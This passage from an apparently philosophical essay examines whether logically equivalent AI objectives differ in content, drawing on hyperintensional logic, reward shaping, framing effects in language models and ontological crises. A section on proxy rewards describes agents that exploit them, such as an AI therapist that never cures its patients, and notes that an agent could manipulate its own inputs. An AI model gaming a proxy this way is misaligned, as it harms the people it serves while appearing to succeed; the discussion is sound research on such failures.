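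Coin-91 has the same problem. If programmers use the primitive symbols $C$ and $K$ for the two rules, Carnap's test no longer tells the rules apart. Church therefore required synonymy instead of L-equivalence in the second and third kinds of step, and allowed further steps that replace a symbol with a synonymous longer expression, or the reverse. Under this amended relation, called synonymous isomorphism, $C$ and $K$ remain different because they are short for different rules. However, applying the test requires the language to have rules of synonymy first.

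The name for the whole problem came later, when Cresswell (1975), in *Hyperintensional Logic*, called a context hyperintensional if it does not respect logical equivalence. Philosophers now usually apply the term to contexts that do not respect necessary equivalence of any kind. On that usage, it does not matter for Coin-91 whether arithmetic is part of logic.

### Contents with parts

Cresswell adapted an idea of David Lewis's that resembles Carnap's but does not depend on a particular language. Every expression has both an intension $I$ and a meaning $M$, and for a simple symbol the two are the same. Suppose a complex expression consists of a functor $\delta$, such as "and", and the expressions $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ that it joins. Then

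$$I(\delta\,\alpha_1\dots\alpha_n)=I(\delta)\big(I(\alpha_1),\dots,I(\alpha_n)\big),$$

$$M(\delta\,\alpha_1\dots\alpha_n)=\langle M(\delta),M(\alpha_1),\dots,M(\alpha_n)\rangle.$$

The meaning lists what went into calculating the intension. Different calculations can result in the same intension, just as 7 times 13 and 90 plus 1 both give 91. The meaning of Coin-91 has the form ⟨and, $c$, ⟨if, $p$, $w$⟩⟩, while the meaning of Coin is just $c$.

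Cresswell pointed out that even when equivalent sentences have different meanings, anyone who believes one still believes the others if "believes that" is a function whose inputs are intensions. He therefore let some functors take meanings as inputs. An agent can pursue Coin without pursuing Coin-91 only if "pursues" is a functor of this kind.

Later theories of structured propositions often put things and properties themselves in the list. On such a theory, "Robin loves Batman" expresses ⟨Robin, loving, Batman⟩. Coin-91 then contains the wall, the number 91 and the property of being prime, none of which are in Coin. Coin-87 contains a different number, so it is a third objective. But these theories cannot separate sentences that differ only in which name they use for the same thing. If Mike is Jack the Ripper, "Mike is Mike" and "Mike is Jack the Ripper" have the same parts in the same order.

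In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on hyperintensionality, Jespersen and Duží also object that a sequence does not determine a structure. The list ⟨and, $c$, $w$⟩ contains three items but does not specify that the first is to be applied to the other two.

### Worlds where 91 is prime

Another remedy keeps contents as sets of worlds but adds impossible worlds, in which some truth of logic, mathematics or metaphysics fails. In one of these, 91 is prime and the agent touches only the coin, so the agent succeeds under Coin but not under Coin-91.

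Carnap's state-descriptions show how small this change can be. If we treat $p$ as an atomic sentence alongside $c$ and $w$, there are eight state-descriptions. Coin holds in four of them, but Coin-91 holds in only three, since it fails where $c$ and $p$ are true and $w$ is false. If we add a meaning postulate that rules out $p$, four state-descriptions remain, and Coin and Coin-91 hold in the same two of them. So whether Coin and Coin-91 differ depends on which indices we admit, as it did for Coin and Wall. However, a developer can build a level with a displaced coin but not one where 91 is prime.

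With impossible worlds, we can also ask what would follow if 91 were prime. The usual account of counterfactuals considers the possible worlds most like ours where the "if" clause is true. When there are none, the counterfactual counts as true, whatever its "then" clause. So "If 91 were prime, Coin would require touching the wall" is true, and so is the same sentence about Coin-91. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Daniel Nolan about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared. The usual account counts both as true because squaring the circle is impossible. Timothy Williamson defends that account against such examples.

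A description of an impossible world where 91 is prime must also specify whether 7 × 13 is still 91 there, and how words such as "not" and "and" work. Cresswell described a dilemma about "not". If it works as it does in possible worlds, a sentence and its double negation still have the same content. If it works differently, the ordinary truth table no longer determines what "not" means.

"And" raises the same difficulty. If "and" works normally in every world, adding worlds where 91 is prime separates Coin from Coin-91 but leaves "coin and wall" equivalent to "wall and coin". If it can work in any way, some impossible world makes "coin and wall" true and "wall and coin" false, and almost no two sentences have the same content.

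### What exactly makes a rule satisfied

A world in which the agent touches the coin also includes the weather in Lisbon, which is irrelevant to Coin. Truthmaker semantics replaces whole worlds with smaller things such as states and events. Champollion (2024) explains in *Truthmaker Semantics and Natural Language Semantics* that a truthmaker may be partial or even incoherent, but it must be wholly relevant to the sentence it makes true.

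The rules for complex sentences go back to Bas van Fraassen. An atomic sentence $a$ has one truthmaker, $\{a^+\}$, and one falsemaker, $\{a^-\}$. "Not" swaps truthmakers and falsemakers. A truthmaker of "A and B" combines a truthmaker of A with a truthmaker of B, while any falsemaker of A or of B is a falsemaker of "A and B". Any truthmaker of A or of B is a truthmaker of "A or B", while a falsemaker of "A or B" combines a falsemaker of A with a falsemaker of B. If we again read "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", these rules give the following result.

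| Rule | Truthmakers | Falsemakers |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | $\{c^+\}$ | $\{c^-\}$ |
| Coin-91 | $\{c^+,p^-\}$ and $\{c^+,w^+\}$ | $\{c^-\}$ and $\{p^+,w^-\}$ |

Touching the coin is enough to make Coin true. Coin-91 also requires either the fact that 91 is not prime or a touch of the wall. One of Coin-91's falsemakers cannot occur, but the theory allows incoherent states.

Kit Fine has applied this approach to commands, which are closer to objectives than statements are. In *Compliance and Command I* (Fine 2018), a command's meaning consists of the actions that comply with it and the actions that contravene it. *Compliance and Command III* extends the theory to commands of the form "if S then do X", like the second half of Coin-91.

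The two rules still differ if the primality of 91 is removed from the table, as one might argue it should be because it is not an action and so has no place in the meaning of a command. Coin-91 then has two exact truthmakers, touching the coin and touching both the coin and the wall. Coin has only the first, because touching the wall is irrelevant to it.

### What a rule is about

The simplest objection to treating Coin and Coin-91 as one rule is that only Coin-91 is about walls. Stephen Yablo's theory of aboutness makes this objection precise. In this theory, a topic corresponds to a question, which groups possible worlds by which answer is true in them. For example, "How many stars are there?" puts two worlds in the same group if they contain the same number of stars. The full content of a sentence consists of its topic and the set of worlds where the sentence is true.

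Coin's topic is whether the agent touches the coin, which divides the worlds into two groups. If a rule's topic combines the topics of its parts, Coin-91 is also about whether the agent touches the wall, so its topic divides the worlds into four groups. The rules are true in the same worlds but differ in topic. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an observer may see Mary eating an ice cream without seeing that she is eating it and that John either has chips or does not. The longer description is partly about John, who may be out of sight.

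This method cannot distinguish Coin-91 from Coin-87. The questions of whether 91 is prime and whether 87 is prime each have the same answer in every possible world, so each puts all the worlds in one group and adds nothing to the topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against Yablo with the sentences "Hobbes squared the circle" and "Daniel Nolan squared the circle". They seem to be about different people, but neither is true in any possible world, so no way of grouping possible worlds can separate them.

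### Contents as procedures

Pavel Tichý proposed that the meaning of an expression is a procedure, which he called a construction. Marie Duží and others have developed his system, Transparent Intensional Logic. Yiannis Moschovakis and Reinhard Muskens hold the related view that the sense of an expression is an algorithm for finding what it stands for. Jespersen and Duží describe a theory by Chris Fox and Shalom Lappin, who distinguish the values of a function from the operations that compute them. For example, two different grammars can generate exactly the same strings.

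Coin and Coin-91 are different procedures. Someone applying Coin only checks whether the agent touched the coin. Someone applying Coin-91 makes the same check and then divides 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Since 7 divides 91 evenly, 91 is not prime and there is no need to look at the wall. For Coin-87, the divisions stop at 3 because 3 divides 87 evenly.

Compilers, which translate programs into a form a machine can run, can introduce this difference. A compiler can save time by evaluating fixed expressions before the program runs. It might work out that 91 is not prime and delete the clause about the wall, so the developer writes Coin-91 but the machine runs Coin. If objectives are procedures, the compiler has changed the objective without changing any score.

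### Water and H2O

If water is H2O in every possible world, as many philosophers hold, then "fill the tank with water" and "fill the tank with H2O" have the same intension. The two rules still differ, because people could use the word "water" long before anyone knew what water is made of.

Two-dimensional semantics deals with such cases by dividing meaning into content and character. Content is a set of possible worlds, as before, and character is a function that gives the content for each context of use. David Kaplan developed the idea for words such as "I", which refers to Elvis when Elvis says it and to Aretha when Aretha does. Other philosophers have extended it to "water", which refers to XYZ when used in a world where the clear liquid in the lakes is another substance, XYZ. The table shows when an agent satisfies "fill the tank with water".

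| Liquid in the speakers' lakes | Tank holds H2O | Tank holds XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | satisfied | not satisfied |
| XYZ | not satisfied | satisfied |

Each row gives a content, and the whole table represents the character. For "fill the tank with H2O", both rows would be the same as the upper row of this table. The two rules therefore differ in character, although they have the same content for speakers on Earth.

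This does not distinguish Coin-91 from Coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "human" and "human and such that 2 + 2 = 4" have the same content in every context. The same is true of Coin and Coin-91, because 91 is divisible by 7 in every context.

### How fine is fine enough

The next table applies each method to four pairs of rules. It assumes that "and" works normally in impossible worlds, that truthmaker semantics treats the facts about 91 and 87 as different states, and that a procedure includes the order of its steps.

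| Method | Coin, Coin-91 | Coin-91, Coin-87 | "coin and wall", "wall and coin" | "water", "H2O" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | same | same | same | same |
| Two-dimensional semantics | same | same | same | different |
| Topics | different | same | same | same |
| Truthmakers | different | different | same | same |
| Impossible worlds | different | different | same | different |
| Structured contents | different | different | different | same |
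| Intensional isomorphism | different | different | different | different |
| Procedures | different | different | different | different |

Few developers would regard "touch the coin and the wall" and "touch the wall and the coin" as different objectives if neither specifies an order. A method that separates Coin from Coin-91 may separate these too. If it gives every sentence its own content, there is little point in distinguishing contents from sentences, since one reason to do so is that different sentences can mean the same thing.

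Jespersen and Duží ask "how hyper" hyperintensions are. The definition requires only that they be finer than necessary equivalence. This rules out some substitutions but doesn't show which remain valid, and a complete theory also needs a limit on how fine contents can be. Jespersen and Duží accept that one theory may need more than one such limit for different purposes.

We also can't rank the methods from coarse to fine. Two-dimensional semantics separates "water" from "H2O" but not Coin from Coin-91, while structured contents do the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same lack of order in ordinary language. Lois Lane can know that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is. But if Clark Kent is there because he loves the Guggenheim Museum, then Superman is also there because he loves it, since they are the same person. So "because" is coarser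 than "knows" here, but it is finer in another case. Lois knows that Clark Kent loves the museum if and only if she knows that the sentence "Clark Kent loves the museum" is true. But the sentence is true because he loves the museum, and he does not love the museum because he loves the museum.

Salmon's *Synonymy* summarizes three standards for synonymy that Church proposed. On the coarsest, two expressions are synonymous if they are logically equivalent. On the middle one, they are synonymous if the rules of Church's lambda calculus, a notation for functions, can convert one into the other. The finest requires synonymous isomorphism. Salmon thinks the coarsest standard is hopeless as an account of what people believe, and that the middle one also conflicts with how we talk about beliefs.

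Benson Mates suggested that even synonyms can't always be substituted for each other in sentences about belief. A philosopher might doubt that everyone who believes that something lasted less than a fortnight believes that it lasted less than a period of fourteen days, but would not doubt that everyone who believes it lasted less than a fortnight believes it lasted less than a fortnight. Church replied by translating both claims into German, which has no single word for "fortnight". They become the same German sentence, so nobody could doubt one without the other. Church concluded that the doubt was about the English words. Coin and Coin-91 would remain different in German, because a translation of Coin-91 still mentions a wall and a prime number.

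A more basic objection is that Coin and Coin-91 cannot be two different contents. Suppose that every content has exactly one negation, which is true whenever the original is false and false whenever it is true. Coin and Coin-91 are false in the same cases, so they have the same negation. That negation also has exactly one negation, which must be both Coin and Coin-91, so they are the same content. To resist this argument, one has to deny that a content has only one negation, as truthmaker semantics does. Swapping the columns of its table gives the negation of Coin one truthmaker and the negation of Coin-91 two, although both negations are true in the same possible cases. But then the truth table no longer fully explains "not", and defenders of fine contents have to supply the rest of the explanation.

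### Goals as preferences over policies

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest a much coarser standard for objectives, based on the distinction between a sentence's form and its meaning. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and its passive counterpart differ in form but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, Abel and Ho treat rewards as the form of a goal and preferences over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards add up over time to a value for each policy, and what matters is how those values rank the policies.

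This standard has a basis in decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function can represent them. Multiplying that function by a positive number or adding a constant gives another function that represents the same preferences. Abel and Ho therefore count two utility functions as having the same meaning if they represent the same preferences. Coin and Coin-91 trivially pass this test when they serve as reward functions, because their rewards match on every transition. A utility function and its double also pass, although they assign different numbers. If an objective's verdicts are numbers, the function and its double differ in intension, so the preference standard is coarser than both Carnap's intensions and the hyperintensional methods.

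Once we separate form from meaning, we can also ask which meanings a form can express. Abel and Ho report a 2021 theorem about reward functions that depend only on the agent's current situation, not its history. In every finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such function can express. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms and turns left or right in each, and a policy is acceptable if it turns the same way in both. If the discounted rewards for left and right are $l_1$ and $r_1$ in one room and $l_2$ and $r_2$ in the other, the acceptable policies score $l_1+l_2$ and $r_1+r_2$, and the unacceptable ones score $l_1+r_2$ and $r_1+l_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

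Abel and Ho hold that the form of a goal can still matter. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" are similar in meaning, but the second is easier to start planning from, because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Some forms of reward also let an algorithm calculate the best policy efficiently. On their account, two agents could have the same goal but represent it differently.

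### Shaped and doubled rewards

Abel and Ho's main example of a change in form that preserves meaning is potential-based shaping, which rewards an agent for changes in a number attached to each state. They illustrate it with a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also tries to beat the previous day's time. If the runner earns a point for each minute gained but loses none for minutes lost, the best plan is to alternate between slowing down by ten minutes and speeding up by ten. Taking away a point for each minute lost removes this incentive.

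In the earlier example of the gem and the ledge, shaping changed the values of the two routes from 5 and 9 to 3 and 7. Doubling the original rewards would make the values 10 and 18. The coin route has the higher value in all three cases, so the three reward functions have the same meaning by the preference standard. But shaping leaves the difference between the routes at 4, while doubling increases it to 8.

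This matters when goals combine, and Abel and Ho emphasize that they do, as when someone wants to run a marathon and avoid injury. Suppose an agent can take either a coin or a gem. One reward function gives 3 for the coin, another gives 4 for the gem, and the agent maximizes their sum, so it takes the gem. If we double the first function, the coin is worth 6 and the agent takes the coin. On its own, the doubled function represents the same preferences as the original, but substituting it changes the preferences that the sum represents. Cresswell's paradox about belief has the same form, because replacing a part with an equivalent part changes the whole. Shaping does not have this effect, because adding a shaped reward function to another gives a shaped version of their original sum.

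Preferences over policies are therefore too coarse to serve as the meaning of goals that combine by addition. A slightly finer standard, which compares the differences between policies' scores, handles both cases. The table compares several standards, where $R$ is any reward function that distinguishes between policies, and the shaping term is not zero everywhere.

| Two goals are the same if they agree on | $R$ and $R$ with shaping | $R$ and $2R$ | Coin and Coin-91 |
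|---|---|---|---|
| the best policies | same | same | same |
| the order of all policies | same | same | same |
| differences between policies' scores | same | different | same |
| the reward for each transition | different | different | same |
| the procedure that calculates the reward | different | different | different |

The top two standards are easy to confuse, and Abel and Ho use both. They define meaning by preferences over policies, but equate it with optimal behaviour when they discuss shaping. A function that gives 10 points for the coin, 5 for the wall and 0 for neither has the same best policy as one that gives 10 for the coin, 0 for the wall and 5 for neither, but the two functions rank different outcomes second.

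Whether shaping makes a hyperintensional difference depends on what counts as a verdict. If the verdict is the reward for each transition, $R$ and its shaped version differ in ordinary intension, and every finer method separates them too. If the verdict is the set of best policies in each environment, they are cointensional, like Coin and Coin-91. Two-dimensional semantics then can't separate them, because the extra terms cancel algebraically in every context, but the other methods can. In the example with the ledge, the shaped rule is partly about being on the ledge, its structured content includes the potential, and its procedure looks up two potentials at every step. Truthmakers for a score would include facts about those potentials. The two rules could have different best policies only in an impossible world where the extra terms failed to cancel.

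## Whether such fine differences ever change behaviour

A developer might agree that Coin and Coin-91 have different contents and still see no reason to care. The two rules give the same verdict on every act in every possible level. That includes every level the developer builds for training or testing and every level the agent meets after release. A difference between objectives that can never affect a score or an outcome seems irrelevant to what an agent will do.

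### An agent that knows all of mathematics

The objection is correct for an ideal agent. In the standard logic of belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world it has not ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such an agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its beliefs. It also believes that 91 is not prime, because this is true in every possible world.

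Suppose this agent chooses the act $a$ with the highest expected score,

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,V(a,w),$$

where $w$ ranges over possible worlds, $P(w)$ is the probability the agent gives to each, and $V(a,w)$ is the objective's verdict on the act there. Coin and Coin-91 have the same $V$ in every world, so the two sums are equal whatever the probabilities are. No evidence about the world could lead the agent to act differently on one rule than on the other.

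### An agent that thinks 91 is prime

Real agents make mistakes in arithmetic. An agent that pursues Coin-91 and wrongly believes that 91 is prime will try to touch both the coin and the wall. Since collecting the coin ends a CoinRun level, the agent has to touch the wall first. Its behaviour looks no different in ordinary levels, where the coin is at the wall. But if the coin is halfway along, the agent runs past it, touches the wall and comes back. An agent with the same false belief that pursues Coin goes straight to the coin.

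The detour can lower the agent's score. With a discount factor of 0.99, a coin is worth 61% of its full value if the agent collects it on step 50, but only 8% on step 250. Ordinary rewards can therefore distinguish these two agents, even though the reward functions for Coin and Coin-91 are identical. The low score results from the objective and the false belief together, so training could remove the detour by changing either one. If training corrects only the belief, the agent will detour again once someone persuades it that 91 is prime.

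Uncertainty is enough to produce the difference. Suppose the agent assigns probability $q$ to 91 being prime, and the trip to the wall will kill it with probability $d$. By its own estimate, going straight to the coin satisfies Coin-91 with probability $1-q$, and going to the wall first satisfies it with probability $1-d$. It should go to the wall first if $q$ is greater than $d$. If the risk of dying is 10%, an agent that is 20% confident that 91 is prime will go to the wall first, and one that is 5% confident will not. The ideal agent's formula cannot describe either of them, because it gives zero probability to anything false in every possible world.

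A competent agent would divide 91 by 7. The problem is more serious when checking takes a lot of computation. We could replace the clause about 91 with "if the smallest prime factor of $N$ ends in 7, also touch the wall", where $N$ is too long for the agent to factor before the level ends. If that factor in fact ends in 3, this rule is cointensional with Coin, but an agent pursuing it may still go to the wall as a precaution without making a mistake.

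When an agent that pursues Coin-91 learns that 91 = 7 × 13, its detours should stop. From then on it acts like an agent that pursues Coin, although its objective has not changed.

### Goals stated in a model that the agent abandons

Learning can also separate goals that used to seem equivalent. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies this possibility for agents whose goals refer to their own model of the world. In his main example, an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor believes that the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. "Stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" referred to the same place in the old model, but now refer to the fifth and fourth places respectively. De Blanc finds the right end the most plausible choice and the fourth place just about defensible.

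He proposes translating the goal. If $U$ gives the value of each state in the old model, and $\phi$ maps each state in the new model to probabilities over old states, then $U\circ\phi$ gives values for the new states. He looks for two maps, $\phi$ and one in the other direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. These predictions cover where each move leads and what the agent sees, which is only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

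De Blanc's program found several solutions. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The first row of the table shows the translation of his goal. The second row shows the same map applied to a goal he does not discuss, which is to stand in the third of the four places.

| Goal in the old corridor | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
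|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stand in place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| stand in place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The old third place was both third from the left and second from the right. The translation gives full value to the new place second from the right and about half to the one third from the left. It would do so even if the programmers had written "third from the left", because it uses only the values of the old states, not the words that specified them. An agent that also kept the description could follow what the programmers wrote.

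Corridors with five places are possible, but the agent's old model left them out. Once $P$, the set of possible cases, includes them, the two descriptions differ in ordinary intension, so no hyperintensional difference is required.

A change of physics is harder to handle. De Blanc imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model without atoms replaces the old one, the goal no longer refers to anything. Defining the goal by the agent's sensory inputs would avoid this, since those stay the same when the model changes. But de Blanc rejects this because people care about the world outside the agent, and an agent could manipulate its inputs. He describes his own method as ad hoc, and it works only for small models with finitely many states.

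### Equivalent descriptions and human choices

Experiments on people show that equivalent descriptions can lead to different choices even when the arithmetic is easy. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would.

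| Wording | Respondents | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| people saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| people who die | 155 | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life gained or lost counts for less. Suppose, for example, that saving $n$ people has value $\sqrt n$ and losing them has value $-\sqrt n$. Saving 200 is then worth 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain outcome is better. Losing 400 is worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble is better.

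Tversky and Kahneman also found that making an equivalence obvious can change people's choices. Students made two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a gamble, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a gamble. Most students (73%) chose the sure gain and the second gamble, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, although it is plainly better, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When they did the addition for another group and presented the two combinations as single gambles, all 86 people chose the better one.

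In *The Logic of Framing Effects*, Berto and Özgün (2023) look for the kind of logic that such cases require. They begin with physicians who tend to favour surgery when they hear that 90% of patients survive the first month, but not when they hear that 10% die. Neither missing concepts nor difficult calculation can explain this effect, because the physicians have the concepts of survival and mortality and both sentences are easy to understand. Berto and Özgün suggest that hearing about survival may not make the physicians think about death.

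In their model, an agent's long-term memory consists of cells, each with a set of possible worlds and a topic. Working memory holds one cell at a time. The agent actively believes a sentence if it is true in all the worlds in that cell and the sentence's topic is part of the cell's topic. Someone may therefore actively believe that 90% survive without actively believing that 10% die, even if their long-term memory contains the fact that the two are equivalent. Likewise, an agent that pursues Coin-91 might have learned that 91 = 7 × 13 and still go to the wall because it isn't thinking about factors.

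Some framing effects are rational. A physician who quotes the survival rate may be hinting that surgery is a good idea, and the choice of words is then evidence. Even an ideal agent could respond to wording that carries information. *Against extensionality* also defends some framing effects as rational, contrary to the textbook view.

### Equivalent prompts and language models

Language models show large framing effects too. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used problems like the one about the disease and others about money, storm damage and a wildfire. Each problem had gain and loss versions with the same facts. The models first answered without further information. In other runs, they could read two to four cards about the options before answering.

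| Model | Safe choice, gain wording | Safe choice, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

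The smaller gaps do not show that the models noticed the equivalence, because most of the cards counted against the gamble and gave the models a separate reason to choose the safe option under either wording. The models were also much less capable than the best models of 2026, and they had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

Reasoning may make models less sensitive to how options are presented. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models and found that the order of two options hardly affected reasoning models but strongly affected conversational ones. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be the main difference between the two groups. They report a similar contrast for gains and losses, but that test compared a chance of winning $100 with a chance of losing $100, which are different outcomes rather than two descriptions of the same one.

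Models give more consistent advice across two equivalent descriptions when the prompt states both than when it tells them to work out the equivalence. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims, giving either the probability of success or the probability of failure. The advice moved between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases, but directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. In a further test on three models, the advice changed in 34.2% of cases with conversational prompts, 22.8% when the prompt told the model to identify both probabilities and reason from them, and 6.7% when the prompt stated both. That last rate is close to the 7.1% found when the models received an identical prompt again.

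We would expect this result if Berto and Özgün's account also applied to language models, since a prompt with both probabilities brings up both topics. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports a related result. GPT-4o and o3 showed framing effects in worded scenarios, but when the same choices appeared as pure mathematics, both models judged the options equivalent every time. They could work out the equivalence, but their choices in the worded versions did not reflect it.

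Some framing effects also occur where there is only one right answer, so a change in preferences cannot explain them. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) reports that using "more" or "less" in a question biases models' comparisons of numbers. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) found that good accuracy on individual questions did not mean that models got every phrasing right. In the paper's illustration, a model answers yes both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?" However, many of the paper's other variants add a premise, so they are not strictly equivalent.

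The same caution applies to the largest study, Wang and Zhang's *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026). They gave 82 models a vote in which choosing option A was safe and choosing B could be fatal if too few others did. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent, but only the second states that everyone survives if more than half choose B. The first mentions death below that threshold, and the reader has to infer what happens above it. Some of the shift could therefore be a response to different information.

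### Putting beliefs into the index

A defender of ordinary intensions can accept all this evidence, because two wordings of a problem are two different inputs to a language model. The model can answer them differently, just as an agent can act differently in two levels. If each prompt counts as an index, the model's policy is a function with different values at two indices.

The same method works for agents with false beliefs. Let an index be a pair $(l,b)$, where $l$ is a level and $b$ is the agent's state of belief, including any limits on what it can calculate. The table shows what two agents do in a level where the coin is halfway along.

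| The agent believes that 91 is | Agent that pursues Coin | Agent that pursues Coin-91 |
|---|---|---|
| not prime | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| prime | goes to the coin | goes to the wall, then the coin |

The two policies differ in the second row, so they have different intensions over these richer indices. A developer could find the difference by changing the agent's beliefs about arithmetic, without using the finer logics.

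The objectives themselves remain cointensional, though. Coin-91 depends on whether 91 is prime, not on whether the agent believes it is. An agent that believes 91 is prime and touches only the coin still satisfies Coin-91, although it thinks it has failed. Coin and Coin-91 agree on every act at every pair $(l,b)$. A rule that depended on the agent's belief would be a third objective, and an agent could satisfy it without visiting the wall by getting rid of the belief.

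Berto and Özgün's logic has the same structure. It evaluates sentences at pairs of a world and a memory cell, so its indices already contain more than worlds. "90% survive" and "10% die" are still true at exactly the same pairs. Only reports of what the agent actively believes can change with the memory cell. To explain why the reports about survival and death differ, the logic needs topics as well as worlds.

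Richer indices can therefore describe the behaviour of both CoinRun agents, but they do not explain it. In the second row of the table, the agents have the same level and the same belief about 91. If an objective were just its intension, they would also have the same objective, and we could not explain why only one goes to the wall. One way to explain this is to give objectives finer contents. Another is to say that the agent with Coin-91 considers worlds in which 91 is prime, but these are the impossible worlds of the finer logics. On Stalnaker's approach, the agent is mistaken about the intension of the words for Coin-91. The agent's state $b$ then has to include the words it uses to represent its objective.

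All three explanations keep track of how the agent represents its objective, but they differ in where they put that information. Whether the result still counts as an intensional theory is partly a matter of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is "fuzzy" what counts as sticking with standard possible-worlds semantics. To predict behaviour, we mainly need to know whether the agent's representation affects its choices, which depends on what it can calculate and what it has in mind when it acts.

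### Treating means as ends

Ordinary intensions can distinguish pursuing something for its own sake from pursuing it as a means, although this can look like another difference too fine for them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. Both explanations fit her choice, but they imply different choices in a possible case where someone offers her a healthy ice cream.

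Confusing them can have serious consequences. Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with three states: a common state, a means and an end. Their true reward function gives 0 in the common state, −1 at the means and a large number $M$ at the end. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the means with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the end, which returns it to the common state. Always moving on earns an average of

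$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

per step. Now suppose a proxy reward function is the same except that it gives $M/20$ at the means. With $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the averages are as follows.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| move on to the end each time | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy stays at the means forever and earns the worst possible true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about proxies that mix a state's true reward with its value, which is the future reward expected from that state. If the proxy contains any share of value, however small, the best policy for the proxy earns −1 when $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

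Such proxies can arise when developers learn a reward function from human choices. People often prefer an outcome because of what it will lead to, but a common learning method treats the preference as a sign of immediate reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It receives proxy rewards whenever a patient briefly resists a compulsion, and the rewards stop when the patient recovers. It could therefore keep assigning short exercises and never build up to the longer ones that would cure the patient.

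In all these cases the proxy and the true objective favour different acts in situations that can easily occur, so we can tell them apart without impossible worlds or structured contents. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because the agent earns nothing extra by waiting in a state that is only a means to the goal.

A finer difference remains only if the means and the end coincide in every possible case. Suppose one agent wants to draw a closed, straight-sided figure with three sides, and another wants one with three angles but draws three sides as a means to that. Any drawing that satisfied one agent would satisfy the other. They could still behave differently if the second agent came to doubt that three sides guarantee three angles, because it would then start counting angles.

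## Whether there is a fact about which objective was learned

In the triangle example, we stipulated that one agent wants three sides and the other wants three angles. With a trained network, developers instead have to infer the objective from what the network does or how it works inside. Some researchers think there is no single right answer about which objective a network learned, because several descriptions of a system's goal can be equally correct.

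### How finely to specify a goal

MacDermott and colleagues define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it maximizes that function. A mouse that keeps turning towards a piece of cheese in a maze scores high for "get the cheese", and a mouse that wanders at random scores low.

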